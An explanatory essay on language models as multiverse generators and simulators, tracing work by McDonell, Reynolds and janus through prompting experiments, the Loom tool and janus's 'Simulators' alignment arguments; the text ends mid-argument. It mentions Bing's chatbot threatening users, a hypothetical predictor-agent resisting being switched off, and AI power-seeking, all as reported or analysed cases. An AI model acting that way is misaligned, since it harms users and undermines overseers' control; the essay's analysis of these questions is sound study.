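# Kyle McDonell, Laria Reynolds and janus on language models as simulators

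## The texts, their authors and how a base model writes

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible next word is in a text. Between 2021 and 2023 Kyle McDonell, Laria Reynolds and a pseudonymous author, janus, published several texts about what such a program is and how to think about the text it produces. McDonell and Reynolds began with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, and described it as a generator of many possible stories. In September 2022 janus presented a more general version of this idea in the essay "Simulators", which likens the model to a law of physics and the characters in its text to things that move under that law. The comparison became popular among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers and users intend. In 2023 McDonell, Reynolds and Murray Shanahan, a researcher at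 DeepMind and Imperial College London, used the same vocabulary in a paper on role-play.

All of these texts lean on a few facts about how a model like GPT-3 produces a page of prose.

### From prediction to text

The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define it as a conditional probability distribution:

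P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far, called the context, and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. For any context, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The prompt is the text a user supplies at the start.

The probabilities come from training on existing text. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to give that token a higher probability next time. Nobody has to label the data by hand because, as Reynolds and McDonell (2021) explain in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, the correct answer for each training example is the next token in the original source. GPT-3's training text ran to hundreds of gigabytes. A base model is a model that has had this training and no later training as an assistant.

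The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Suppose that after a certain context "tea" comes next 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that gives "tea" probability p and "coffee" the rest pays, on average,

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

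and this is smallest at p = 0.7. Betting everything on "tea" would pick the right token most often, but the penalty on the other occasions would be infinite. So training pushes the model towards the whole spread of things people write in a given context, including the rarer ones. If some of the people who write on a subject are joking or mistaken, a good predictor has to leave some probability for that too.

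A prediction is a list of probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a separate, simple program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, runs the model on the longer context, and repeats. This process is called autoregressive sampling, and a stretch of text made this way is called a rollout. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step.

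The random draw is why one prompt can lead to different continuations. Suppose that after the prompt "She opened the letter and", the model gives "read" a probability of 0.4 and "laughed" 0.1. If one run draws "read" and another draws "laughed", the two runs now have different contexts, so the model's next predictions differ too. A few sentences later, one run may be a story about a debt and the other about a prank. The number of possible paths grows fast, and with only two options at each of twenty steps there are more than a million. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) call the tree of all these continuations a multiverse.

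Reynolds and McDonell observe that when there is essentially one correct next token, the model often gives it more than 99% of the probability. Two runs may therefore match for a while and diverge at a few points where the text could plausibly continue in several ways.

The randomness also comes from the program that draws each token, since the network computes the same distribution whenever it gets the same context. Most interfaces have a setting called temperature that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so there is almost no branching. Reynolds and McDonell used that setting for the worked examples in their prompting paper.

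In training, a model's context is always text that already existed, but in a rollout it fills up with the model's own earlier output. An odd or false token stays in the context, and all later predictions are conditioned on it. Reynolds and McDonell warn of "derailment" whenever a model adds to its own prompt this way.

### GPT-3 and the assistants that came after it

A reader who knows language models only through ChatGPT or its successors will probably find the GPT-3 of 2020 strange. It had no fixed role and was not built around one party asking and the other answering. Given a question, it might continue with an answer or with another question, since exam papers often contain lists of questions.

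When Reynolds and McDonell gave GPT-3 one of OpenAI's own prompts for translating French into English, it sometimes continued with another French sentence, or with blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in, instead of translating. To get useful work out of GPT-3, people had to write a text whose likely continuation was what they wanted. Reynolds, McDonell and others called this prompt programming. It changes the model's context but not its weights.

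Shanahan and colleagues describe two simple steps that turn a base model into a chat partner. A program alternates the user's text with the model's, and a hidden opening text gives a short description of the assistant and some sample dialogue. The model then continues the script. Companies usually also fine-tune the model, which, unlike these steps, changes its weights. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Another language model can also do the judging.

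Fine-tuning makes an assistant more polite and more predictable, but less varied. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the website gwern.net, describes a severe loss of diversity after this kind of training. Someone who reads the 2021 papers today and sends the same story opening to a current assistant five times may well get five similar stories and wonder what the talk of multiverses was about. McDonell and Reynolds were describing a system that had not lost diversity in this way. The role-play paper came out after ChatGPT and discusses it, but Shanahan and colleagues still take the base model as their subject.

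### The texts in order

McDonell and Reynolds released both of their GPT-3 papers in February 2021. One argues that prompts without solved examples can do as well as prompts with them, or better. The other is about fiction and tools for writing branching stories. It also appeared in April 2021 in the workshop proceedings of ACM IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces.

The website generative.ink collected essays on the same themes. An unsigned recommendation on the forum LessWrong, *link to language models are multiverse generators*, lists several, including "Language models are multiverse generators", "Methods of prompt programming" and "Prophecies". "Methods of prompt programming" includes a correction from November 2021, so it was online by then.

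"Simulators" followed on LessWrong and generative.ink on 2 September 2022. According to its opening notes, the work was done at Conjecture, an alignment company in London that was then about six months old. The role-play paper appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in *Nature* later that year.

Language models and their users changed a good deal over those two years. In February 2021, the typical user of GPT-3 was someone with special access who was continuing a story or testing a prompt. By May 2023, the public was talking to chatbots, and Shanahan and colleagues had to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened some of its users and declared its love for others. Their paper applies ideas from the first setting to the second, and it is an open question how well those ideas apply there.

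McDonell and Reynolds are also among the seventeen authors listed for "A framework for few-shot language model evaluation", a program that the research group EleutherAI released in September 2021. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, reproduces the citation. The program runs a language model, such as GPT-3, through standard sets of test questions. The two had dealt with a similar subject in their prompting paper, which criticised the way OpenAI tested GPT-3 with few-shot prompts, meaning prompts that contain a few solved examples.

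### The people around GPT-3

Much of the early knowledge about GPT-3 came from hobbyists. OpenAI gave selected people access through an API, which let their own programs send text to the model. Others used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and the model continues the story. Reynolds and McDonell write that successful prompting techniques had spread mostly on blogs and social media among these two groups, and they present their paper as synthesizing and extending that work.

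Reynolds and McDonell credit Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, with the most comprehensive survey of what GPT-3 could do, a long web page of fiction, poetry and parodies with advice on prompting. They also cite a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who got GPT-3 to work through mathematics problems step by step inside AI Dungeon, and Zachary Robertson, who did something similar through dialogue. Another source is an essay on rationalisation by Eliezer Yudkowsky from LessWrong, where much of the discussion of AI alignment takes place. They cite Leo Gao's 2020 blog post "Building AGI Using Language Models" for the claim that a system which predicts language must also model human behaviour and the physical world.

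According to the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*, Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 with Leahy and Sid Black, at first to replicate GPT-3. Gao is also the first author of the evaluation software that lists McDonell and Reynolds, and one of the eight people janus thanks for comments on "Simulators".

EleutherAI released a series of open models, from GPT-Neo in March 2021 to GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. According to its *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, all of the group's previous founders left to do alignment research full time, at OpenAI and at Conjecture, which Leahy co-founded in March 2022. This makes it less surprising that an essay on the nature of GPT came out of Conjecture in autumn 2022.

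In February 2021 McDonell and Reynolds listed no university or company as an affiliation, only email addresses at their own domain, knc.ai. They thanked Lav Varshney for discussions, Michael Ivanitskiy and John Balis for help with the text, and Miles Brundage and OpenAI for access to GPT-3. By September 2021 they were contributors to EleutherAI's software, and the role-play paper lists EleutherAI as the affiliation of both.

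That is fairly good evidence of a shared community, in which people read one another, used the same tools and sometimes worked on the same projects. It is weaker evidence about who influenced whom, because a citation shows that an author knew a text and found it useful, but not where an idea began. The acknowledgements hardly help, since no name appears in more than one of the three sets (one for the two 2021 papers, one for "Simulators" and one for the role-play paper).

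### Who wrote what

Reynolds and McDonell wrote both 2021 papers together, with Reynolds as first author. That order is not alphabetical, so it may reflect who did more, but neither paper describes how they divided the work. The role-play paper lists Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, in that order, and also doesn't describe who wrote which part. The citation for the evaluation software lists names alphabetically from the third onwards, so McDonell's place in it doesn't show the size of McDonell's contribution. The multiverse idea belongs to both McDonell and Reynolds, and crediting it to only one of them would be a guess.

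The role-play paper makes the origins of its vocabulary clearer by crediting its two main images separately. Shanahan and colleagues cite the 2021 fiction paper for the picture of a tree of possible texts in which each branch is a distinct "world". They cite janus for the idea of the model as a simulator and the characters it generates as simulacra. Two of the three authors were therefore partly citing themselves. The paper develops a third image, the role-play of its title, at greatest length.

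The website's prompting guide began as an adaptation of the second half of the 2021 prompting paper, according to a note at the top of the guide. Long passages are nearly word for word the same. Both texts, for instance, compare GPT-3 to a "superposition of authors", meaning a probability distribution over the people who might have written the prompt. Because the guide was adapted from the paper, the comparison counts as one observation even though it appears in both. "Simulators" also appeared on the website, so its agreement with the 2021 papers is weak evidence that separate observers of GPT-3 had reached the same view.

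## Prompts and branching stories in the 2021 papers

In the prompting paper, Reynolds and McDonell base their advice on the fact that GPT-3 approximates how people write. Someone who wants a translation should therefore give it a text that a person would continue by translating. They compare finding such a text to the art of persuasion, because it takes a feel for tone, implication and plausibility. They call this approach anthropomorphic but distinguish it from anthropomorphizing the model. The user imagines a human writer to guess what comes next, but GPT-3 differs from any single human writer, and several of the paper's techniques address the differences.

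### Whether examples teach

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reported that the model scored better the more solved examples a prompt contained. A common interpretation was that GPT-3 learned each task from the examples as it ran. Reynolds and McDonell offered a different explanation, which they called task location. On their account, GPT-3 often has the skill already from training, and the examples mostly indicate which skill the text calls for. They still thought examples were the easiest way to convey some tasks, for instance when the answer needs an unusual format.

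Reynolds and McDonell had little money and time, so they tested only one task, translating French to English. A few example translations can't teach a model French, so if adding them to the prompt raises the score, they must help in some other way. They tested Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording overlaps with a human translation, on a scale up to 100.

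Reynolds and McDonell's "simple colon" prompt puts the label "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" on the next line, where the model writes the translation. Their "master translator" prompt introduces a French phrase and describes a masterful translator flawlessly translating it. They also reran the test with OpenAI's prompt format.

| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
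| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's format with ten examples by 5.4 points. On Babbage it lost to that format, 23.5 to 25.1, although the master translator prompt won there. The best evidence for task location is probably the comparison between the colon prompt with and without ten examples. Once the layout had made the task clear, adding the examples changed the score on Curie by only 0.1 points.

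Adding a single example to the colon prompt made both models perform worse. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and found that GPT-3 treated the example as an earlier part of the same story, and the example's content affected the next translation. They call this semantic contamination. The result is easier to explain if the model is continuing a document than if it is learning from the example.

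With 64 examples, OpenAI had reported scores of 36.4 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and 38.3 for one with 13 billion, both higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell used ten examples because limits on the API kept them from running 64.

Reynolds and McDonell also had to guess which of OpenAI's published models they were using. They took Babbage for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and Curie for the 13-billion one, but *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) lists Babbage at 1.3 billion and Curie at 6.7 billion. If that is right, Curie should be compared with OpenAI's 6.7-billion model, which scored 31.6 with one example. The colon prompt's 33.3 is then only 1.7 points above that score and 3.1 below the published score for 64 examples. Mistaken model sizes can't explain the whole gap between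 the published scores and the rerun, since Curie got only 24.1 with one example in OpenAI's format. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that OpenAI had changed the API or used settings they didn't know about. The comparisons within each column of the table don't depend on the model sizes or the cause of the gap.

Reynolds and McDonell also proposed a better test but did not run it. Many of the model's failures without examples were outputs that did not attempt a translation, and an average BLEU score combines these with bad translations. If examples only help the model locate the task, removing the non-attempts should bring the scores for 0 and 64 examples close together. They recommended that benchmarks report scores both with and without such failures.

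### What later experiments found

GPT-3 has almost nothing left to learn about translation from ten examples, so translation tasks can't show whether it can learn from examples. Testing that requires examples with wrong answers, or with answers the model can't have seen in training.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in prompts with random ones from the same set of possible answers. Each prompt contained 16 examples of a classification or multiple-choice task, such as judging the sentiment of a review. Across six language models, including the largest GPT-3, scores mostly fell by 5 points or less. They fell by as much as 16 points when the example texts came from an unrelated source, or when random English words replaced the answers. So the examples helped mainly by showing what kind of text and what range of answers to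 expect. Min and colleagues note that this agrees with the idea of task location.

Pan and colleagues repeated the random-answer test with up to 32 examples and a wider range of model sizes. They also ran a harder test, in which they removed the instructions and replaced the answers with arbitrary numbers, so that "positive" might be 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next. Larger models and more examples made little difference with random answers but a large difference with arbitrary numbers. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did about as well with the numbers as with the real answers, while small models gained hardly anything from extra examples.

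This is strong evidence that task location isn't the whole explanation, at least for the largest version of GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell had run their test on smaller versions, where there was less learning to detect.

A defender of task location could reply that the model is still matching the numbers to categories it already knew. Pan and colleagues concede that this might count as an advanced form of recognising a task. But if working out a new rule from examples is itself one of the known tasks, no experiment of this kind could count against the claim. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes between choosing a familiar task, combining familiar relations, and inferring an unfamiliar rule, and it cites studies in which models infer functions they had not seen. The term "task location" describes choosing a familiar task well, but it doesn't fit inferring an unfamiliar rule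 as easily.

The original claim has held up better for translation itself. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) reports that corrupting the source sentences in a prompt's example pairs has surprisingly little effect, while corrupting the translations can ruin the output. A model would need both halves of each pair to learn vocabulary from them, but the translations alone could be enough to indicate what sort of text to produce.

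*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also gives some evidence about how networks recognise a task. It studies networks that learn to predict sequences from a fixed set of K random processes. One part of the network averages over the sequence so far and produces a list of numbers representing how probable each process is. Over training, the information in that list about which process generated the sequence grows towards its maximum of log₂ K bits, or 6 bits for 64 processes. In this setting, at least, the network recognises a task by assigning probabilities to the candidates.

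### A superposition of authors

The prompting paper's "superposition of authors" is a similar idea, with possible writers in place of processes. A prompt rarely makes clear who is writing it, so the model's predictions have to account for how any of the possible writers might continue.

As an invented example, suppose a text has one of two writers, A or B, who are equally likely at the start. The next line has a probability of 0.2 if A is writing and 0.05 if B is. Multiplying each by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.1 and 0.025, and dividing by their sum gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A second line with the same two probabilities would raise A's probability to about 0.94.

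The prediction for the next word mixes what each writer would do:

P(word | text) = P(A | text) · P(word | A, text) + P(B | text) · P(word | B, text)

If, after the first line, A would write "alas" 10% of the time and B 1% of the time, the mixture gives the word a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.082. This is how an ideal predictor would behave, and it doesn't require GPT-3 to contain a list of writers. "Superposition" is a term from physics, where the parts can cancel each other out, but the parts here are ordinary probabilities and can only add up.

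Reynolds and McDonell recommend writing a prompt that is inconsistent with unwanted continuations as well as consistent with the wanted one. If a prompt consists of the instruction "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, a second French sentence is a reasonable continuation, since the passage to translate may be longer than one sentence. Asking for a translation of "this French sentence" helps, and so does putting the sentence in quotation marks, but the passage could still contain a quoted line of dialogue. Adding the label "English:" after the sentence makes more French much less likely. A long run of solved examples also helps, because by the tenth one the text is unlikely to break the pattern.

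### Borrowed characters and written-out reasoning

Naming a familiar character in a prompt can rule out many unwanted responses in a few words. Instead of listing criteria for a good answer to a moral question, a user can ask what Mahatma Gandhi, Ayn Rand or Eliezer Yudkowsky would answer. Reynolds and McDonell call such a character a memetic proxy, and a stock situation can serve the same purpose. If a user tells GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes, it may produce a comic dialogue in which it always says the user is wrong and gets more and more exasperated. A scene between a teacher and a student implies the desired behaviour and is more likely to keep it stable.

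But a character also brings traits nobody asked for, and the most likely character for a scene may be a poor choice for the task. The paper includes an example, though it doesn't present it as a failure. In a short story with blanks filled in by GPT-3, the narrator uses an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the most qualified person alive or dead, real or fictional, to answer a question. The narrator types in a question about what humankind should do to ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned. The machine picks Elon Musk, which surprises the narrator, who expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. GPT-3 supplied a plausible name for a story about such a machine rather than the best expert, and fame probably does a lot to make a name plausible there.

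If GPT-3 has to answer a reasoning problem in the next token, it has only a single pass through the network to work out the answer. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that it use its own output as a person might use scratch paper, since each token it writes becomes part of the context for later ones. Earlier experimenters had guided GPT-3 through problems by hand. Reynolds and McDonell try to automate this guidance with a "metaprompt", a general opening that the model develops into a procedure for the specific problem. One example is "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

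If the verdict comes before the reasoning, the remaining text tends to justify it, whether or not it is right. This happens in one of the paper's examples, which defines f(x) as x·x and asks for f(f(3)). After the metaprompt, GPT-3 writes that f(f(3)) = f(3·3) = 3·3·3 = 27. On the next line it correctly finds that f(3) = 9, but then repeats 27. The answer is f(9) = 81. The paper prints this output without noting the mistake.

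Another example is a multiple-choice analogy question from an American college admission test, based on the pair "braggart" and "modesty". GPT-3 writes a sensible four-step plan for solving it, but the printed output stops before an answer. The paper shows that GPT-3 will write out steps when prompted to, but it gives no success rates for any of these prompts, so it's unclear how often the steps lead to better answers.

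When a model reasons at length, a program that grades its answer has to find that answer in the text. Reynolds and McDonell's solution is to measure, after each token, how likely the model is to continue with the phrase "Thus, the correct answer is". When that probability peaks, the reasoning is probably finished, and the program inserts the phrase to make the model give its answer.

### Stories as a multiverse

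All of this effort goes into narrowing the range of what GPT-3 might write, whereas the fiction paper is about what a writer can do with the full range.

"Multiversal Views on Language Models" centers on a comparison with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In that interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of a multiverse, and the branches soon stop influencing one another. Reynolds and McDonell compare a prompt to the present state of such a universe, and the prompt's continuations to the branches. They also draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who imagined a universal virtual reality generator that could render every possible physical environment. They call language models a "first approximation" of this generator, an idea that janus's essay on simulators would take much further.

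The comparison with physics is imperfect. In the many-worlds interpretation every branch is real, but a language model produces text only for the branches someone samples, and the others remain probabilities. A writer can also copy a passage from one branch into another, which no observer in a quantum multiverse can do.

The paper's most useful distinction is between two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a story has a hero in a trap and a mysterious mentor. Whether the hero will escape is a question about the future, which the paper calls dynamic multiplicity. The paper uses the term interpretational multiplicity for questions about the present that the text has left open, such as whether the mentor is good or evil. The sum for the two writers above works the same way if "good mentor" and "evil mentor" replace A and B.

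A writer can use the continuations to find ambiguity in a draft. If the mentor turns out to be a villain in half of them, the draft is more ambiguous than the writer may have realised. According to Reynolds and McDonell, readers also imagine different ways the story could continue, and so do the characters. The hero may suspect the mentor, for example, and act accordingly.

The distinction also matters for long stories. GPT-3 could take in only a limited stretch of text, so the start of a novel would soon drop out of its context. The paper reports that users still found it surprisingly easy to keep a story coherent. Its explanation is that the present scene is compatible with many pasts, often including the one already written, and a writer can keep the continuations that fit.

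### The writing tool

A program exploring such a tree has to decide where to branch. Reynolds and McDonell draw distinct tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold. Branching at fixed intervals is wasteful, because in many places only one next token is sensible and a forced alternative produces nonsense.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, drawing that token is enough and the story doesn't split. If the top four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1, drawing them in that order gives four branches, since the first three add up to only 0.85. The resulting tree has long straight stretches and clusters of forks.

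They built this into a writing tool. One view shows the tree and another shows a single branch as ordinary prose. Users can search, bookmark passages, and move parts of the tree around. They can also make separate branches lead to the same event or loop back, which the authors recommend for plots about time travel. *Multiverse Writing*, a web page about the paper, calls the accompanying program Loom. A Loom user sets the number and length of the continuations, then picks which to extend, according to the *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, an introduction to a collection of janus's essays.

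The paper reports on five test users, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Three of them described a sense of creative freedom they had not imagined before. This is the developers' own account of a handful of people, with no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that a tree is better than an ordinary writing assistant. The problems the paper describes with the tool are more informative. When generating text was easy and editing it was hard, users became passive and mostly chose among the model's suggestions. Flaws in the interface could also damage their feeling that the work was theirs. Several features, such as notes kept outside the tree, are meant to get people writing again.

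Selection also makes Loom's output hard to interpret as evidence about GPT-3. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a Harry Potter pastiche that janus made with Loom, in which a professor lectures on magical books that hold many possible stories at once. The lecture reads like a description of GPT-3. The essay calls this a "rigged demo" because janus had worked at it for a long time and picked a favourite, and the essay quotes the best parts. If a writer chooses among five continuations at each of 20 points, the reader sees only 20 of the 100 passages generated, each chosen to suit the writer's taste.

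### The chess engine

A chess engine also considers several moves in each position, then several replies to each, so it generates a branching tree as well. One can even turn its scores into probabilities. If move i has score sᵢ, the standard formula is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where T sets how strongly the best moves dominate. On this objection, "multiverse" is a grand word for something that any step-by-step process with options has, and it impresses people only because the branches happen to be stories.

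The objection is right that branching alone doesn't make language models special, and the beauty of a branch is no argument for the theory. But the probabilities in the two trees mean different things. A chess engine scores moves by how good they are for the player, and the probabilities depend on the chosen T. GPT-3's probabilities estimate how often people write each continuation, including the bad ones. The fair comparison is with a program that learns to predict human chess moves, including blunders. Its tree would be a multiverse of human games in much the same sense.

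In a chess position, everything relevant to the legal moves is known, and the uncertainty is about the players and what they will do next. But a paragraph of fiction leaves most of its world undescribed, so its continuations can differ on what was already true when the paragraph ended. In poker, each player's cards are also hidden, but they come from a known deck of 52, whereas nobody can list in advance the things a story leaves out.

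## Simulator and simulacra in janus's essay

In "Simulators", janus asks what a model like GPT-3 would be if it got extremely good at prediction. Writers on AI alignment had spent years asking the corresponding question about agents, systems that act to achieve a goal. According to janus, hardly anyone had asked it about systems that learn only to predict, partly because such systems had no name.

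### A law and the things that obey it

A simulator, in janus's sense, is a model that has learned by predicting its training data. The data can be text, code, images or game states, and the design of the network doesn't matter. GPT is one kind of simulator. Its training rewards realism and nothing else, and anyone can run it forward in time with the sampling loop. If xₜ is the text after t steps, one step of the loop is:

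draw w from P(w | xₜ), then let xₜ₊₁ be xₜ followed by w

The rule P stays the same at every step and for every text, so janus compares it to a law of physics. A simulacrum is something that appears in the text when the rule runs, such as a character in a story.

In one comparison, janus likens GPT to the rule of Conway's Game of Life, and a piece of text GPT produces to a "glider" in the game. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid under this rule. The rule itself doesn't travel and contains nothing about gliders.

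This distinction affects how to read a test score. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course, because the same laws govern the students who passed. But people say that GPT got a question wrong, even when a different prompt might have led to a right answer. janus thinks this is why users kept finding that GPT-3 could do more than earlier tests had shown. janus's examples include a 400% increase in list-sorting accuracy from a prompt written as Python code.

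The comparison between GPT and physical law fails on where knowledge is stored, as janus partly concedes. A student's knowledge is in the student's brain, which is part of the state that physical law acts on. A ten-word prompt about a battle doesn't contain the battle's date, so if GPT produces the date, it must come from the weights, which correspond to the law. It therefore makes sense to ask what GPT knows, if that means what some prompt could bring out. janus left this difference for a later post.

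A law of physics acts on a complete state, but a text describes a situation only in part, so GPT has to treat the text as evidence about the situation and fill in details as they come up. janus lists this use of evidence among six properties of GPT, along with random sampling and the ability of one simulator to produce many different things.

"Simulacrum" is a looser term than "simulator". In a short document quoted in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, janus writes that simulacra are "physically" strings of text, but that people usually mean a character. A simulated Yudkowsky ends when the scene changes to one without him, although the text continues. People also use a character's name for all its appearances in different conversations. This looseness matters little when discussing fiction, but it makes it hard to count simulacra or to say exactly when one begins.

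### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

*Janus Simulators*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, explains that Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others started the field of alignment before any AI systems were worth aligning. They had to guess what would motivate such systems. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, and janus goes through similar categories to see whether GPT fits any of them.

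janus concludes that GPT isn't an agent, although a character it simulates may be one. An agent has a goal that persists, but the goals in GPT's output change with the prompt. In one example, GPT produces plans for bribes and border crossings when the prompt is about a desperate smuggler. Another prompt would produce the customs officer, and a story can contain both at once. The training text also records people with conflicting aims who often pursue them badly, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, aren't part of anyone's plan.

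An oracle is a system built to give true answers, whereas GPT is trained to match what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Treating GPT as an oracle also hides what it can do when sampled in a loop. In training, the sentence "The answer is a question" provides several examples, and the word "answer" is the target in one and part of the context in the next. Each output can therefore be added to the input for the next prediction, and this loop can continue for hundreds of pages.

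janus would therefore rather have a model simulate a search for the truth, such as a long investigation, than ask it for the result. Someone who thinks of GPT as an oracle might ask a future version for an article from 2000 years ahead that solves the alignment problem. But a finished article presents its conclusions in a different order from the one in which people reached them, and a model with limited power may need to work through the steps.

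A genie is an AI that carries out commands, and a tool is one that does a particular job. GPT can act as either with a suitable prompt, and OpenAI had trained versions of it to follow instructions, but base training doesn't aim at either.

Behaviour cloning is the closest of the older terms. It means learning a skill by predicting what a demonstrator does, and janus accepts that GPT is an example. But janus objects to the term because people associate it with a single demonstrator and a copy that can't do better than the original. GPT learns from a huge number of writers and can continue prompts that nobody has written before.

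To show that a predictor can surpass its demonstrators, janus cites the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts actions from recorded attempts at a task. janus claims that it matched the best results in its field after training on random attempts. A researcher who had also tested the network corrected this in the comments. When trained only on random attempts, it reached 4% of the performance it achieved with expert data. So janus's "supreme counterexample" fails, and the claim that predictors can surpass their demonstrators needs other support.

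### Roleplay sans player

A defender of the agent view could call GPT an agent whose only goal is to play roles well. janus attributes a similar remark to Gwern Branwen and answers it under the heading "Roleplay sans player", meaning roleplay with nobody playing the roles. The answer compares GPT to physics, which governs how every person and rock changes over time, but which would be odd to describe as an agent that cares about doing this accurately.

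The disagreement is partly about how GPT would behave. An agent that valued correct prediction would have reasons to make text more predictable, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off. janus sees nothing in GPT's training that would produce such behaviour, and regards the hidden player as an extra hypothesis without evidence. In a footnote, janus adds that Gwern's view turned out to be subtler, closer to seeing physics as a process that minimises a quantity called free energy. On that view, a good model of the world might have to learn the same kind of thinking as an agent, which would weaken janus's contrast.

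### From the Hamiltonian to the simulator

The comparison with physics goes back to the prompting paper, although it had a smaller job there. In quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian H represents a system's total energy and determines how the system changes. If H is constant, a state ψ evolves as

ψ(t) = exp(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0)

and the exponential is called the time evolution operator. It takes the state at the start and gives the state at time t.

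Reynolds and McDonell say an exact theory of prompting would be about as hard as writing down the Hamiltonian of observable reality, because GPT-3 approximates whatever determined the next token in the original text, including the writer's intentions and the world the writer was describing. They add that people can still write good prompts because they have spent their lives using language.

The generative.ink prompting guide has a passage on this that isn't in the paper. According to the guide, many people wrote the training text, some in different centuries, so the only single function that produced all of it is the time evolution operator for the whole of reality. The guide adds that GPT-3 may not have to learn this function. A network can learn tic-tac-toe from human games without modelling the players' minds, and language may also follow a simpler rule than the universe does. But language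 can't be nearly as self-contained as tic-tac-toe, since people use it to talk about everything else.

"Simulators" treats the trained model itself as a law, like the laws of physics. Training GPT produces a guess at the law for text, much as someone might work out the laws of physics from many observed events. Guessed laws can be run from new starting conditions. If the guess is slightly wrong, the simulation still runs but drifts away from what would really happen.

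The essay keeps much of the prompting paper. Reynolds and McDonell described a prompt as a way of specifying a task, and janus treats it as the starting state of a simulation. Where they saw many possible writers of an ambiguous prompt, janus sees many possible processes that the text might belong to. They had also argued that OpenAI's tests underestimated GPT-3, and janus extends this criticism to quiz-like benchmarks in general, which miss what a model can do over a long stretch of text.

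Even the word "simulation" wasn't new. The prompting paper mentions GPT-3's simulations of well-known figures, and the fiction paper compares language models to Deutsch's virtual reality generator. In both papers, though, simulating is just something GPT-3 can do. Unlike either paper, janus makes "simulator" a category of AI alongside agents and oracles, and argues from it about alignment. janus also separates the simulator from its simulacra, so that a question such as "Is GPT an agent?" can have a different answer for each.

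According to janus, the word came up naturally after hours of using GPT and wasn't the result of a search. This account is consistent with the word developing gradually out of earlier habits of speech, but it doesn't show which earlier text mattered most.

### Any goal can appear in the text

janus calls the first alignment argument the prediction orthogonality thesis. Its premises are roughly these:

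1. An agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. This is the older orthogonality thesis, which the name refers to.
2. It is possible in principle to predict what an agent will do.
3. A model that can predict an agent's next action can also generate the agent's behaviour, by sampling one step after another.

The conclusion is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of incompetence, though the model's own power limits how competent they can be. The argument needs the third premise, which is implicit in the essay, to get from a predictor to something that can act.

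If the thesis is right, a kind and honest character in one conversation is poor evidence about the other characters the same model could produce. Improving the model's predictions also doesn't make its characters better at pursuing their goals, because an accurately simulated confused person is still confused.

The thesis is about what a model can simulate, and the training data may make some agents much easier to elicit than others. One commenter suggested that a model asked to be a superintelligent, misaligned AI would write what a human would write when pretending to be one. Another replied that developers could label each training document with its date and source, then prompt the model with a future date and a scientific journal, so that it has to extrapolate rather than draw on science fiction. Whether this would work depends on how models generalise to labels absent from their training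 data, which can't be inferred from the thesis.

### No reward for steering

The other argument is about the simulator itself. Many alignment researchers expect a capable agent to seek power whatever its final goal is, because power helps with almost any goal. They call this instrumental convergence. janus argues that base training gives a model no incentive for it:

1. Training encourages power-seeking only if it rewards outputs for their later consequences.
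2. Base training scores each prediction against a token that is already fixed, and the prediction has no effect on which tokens come later.
3. So a model can't lower its training penalty by steering events.

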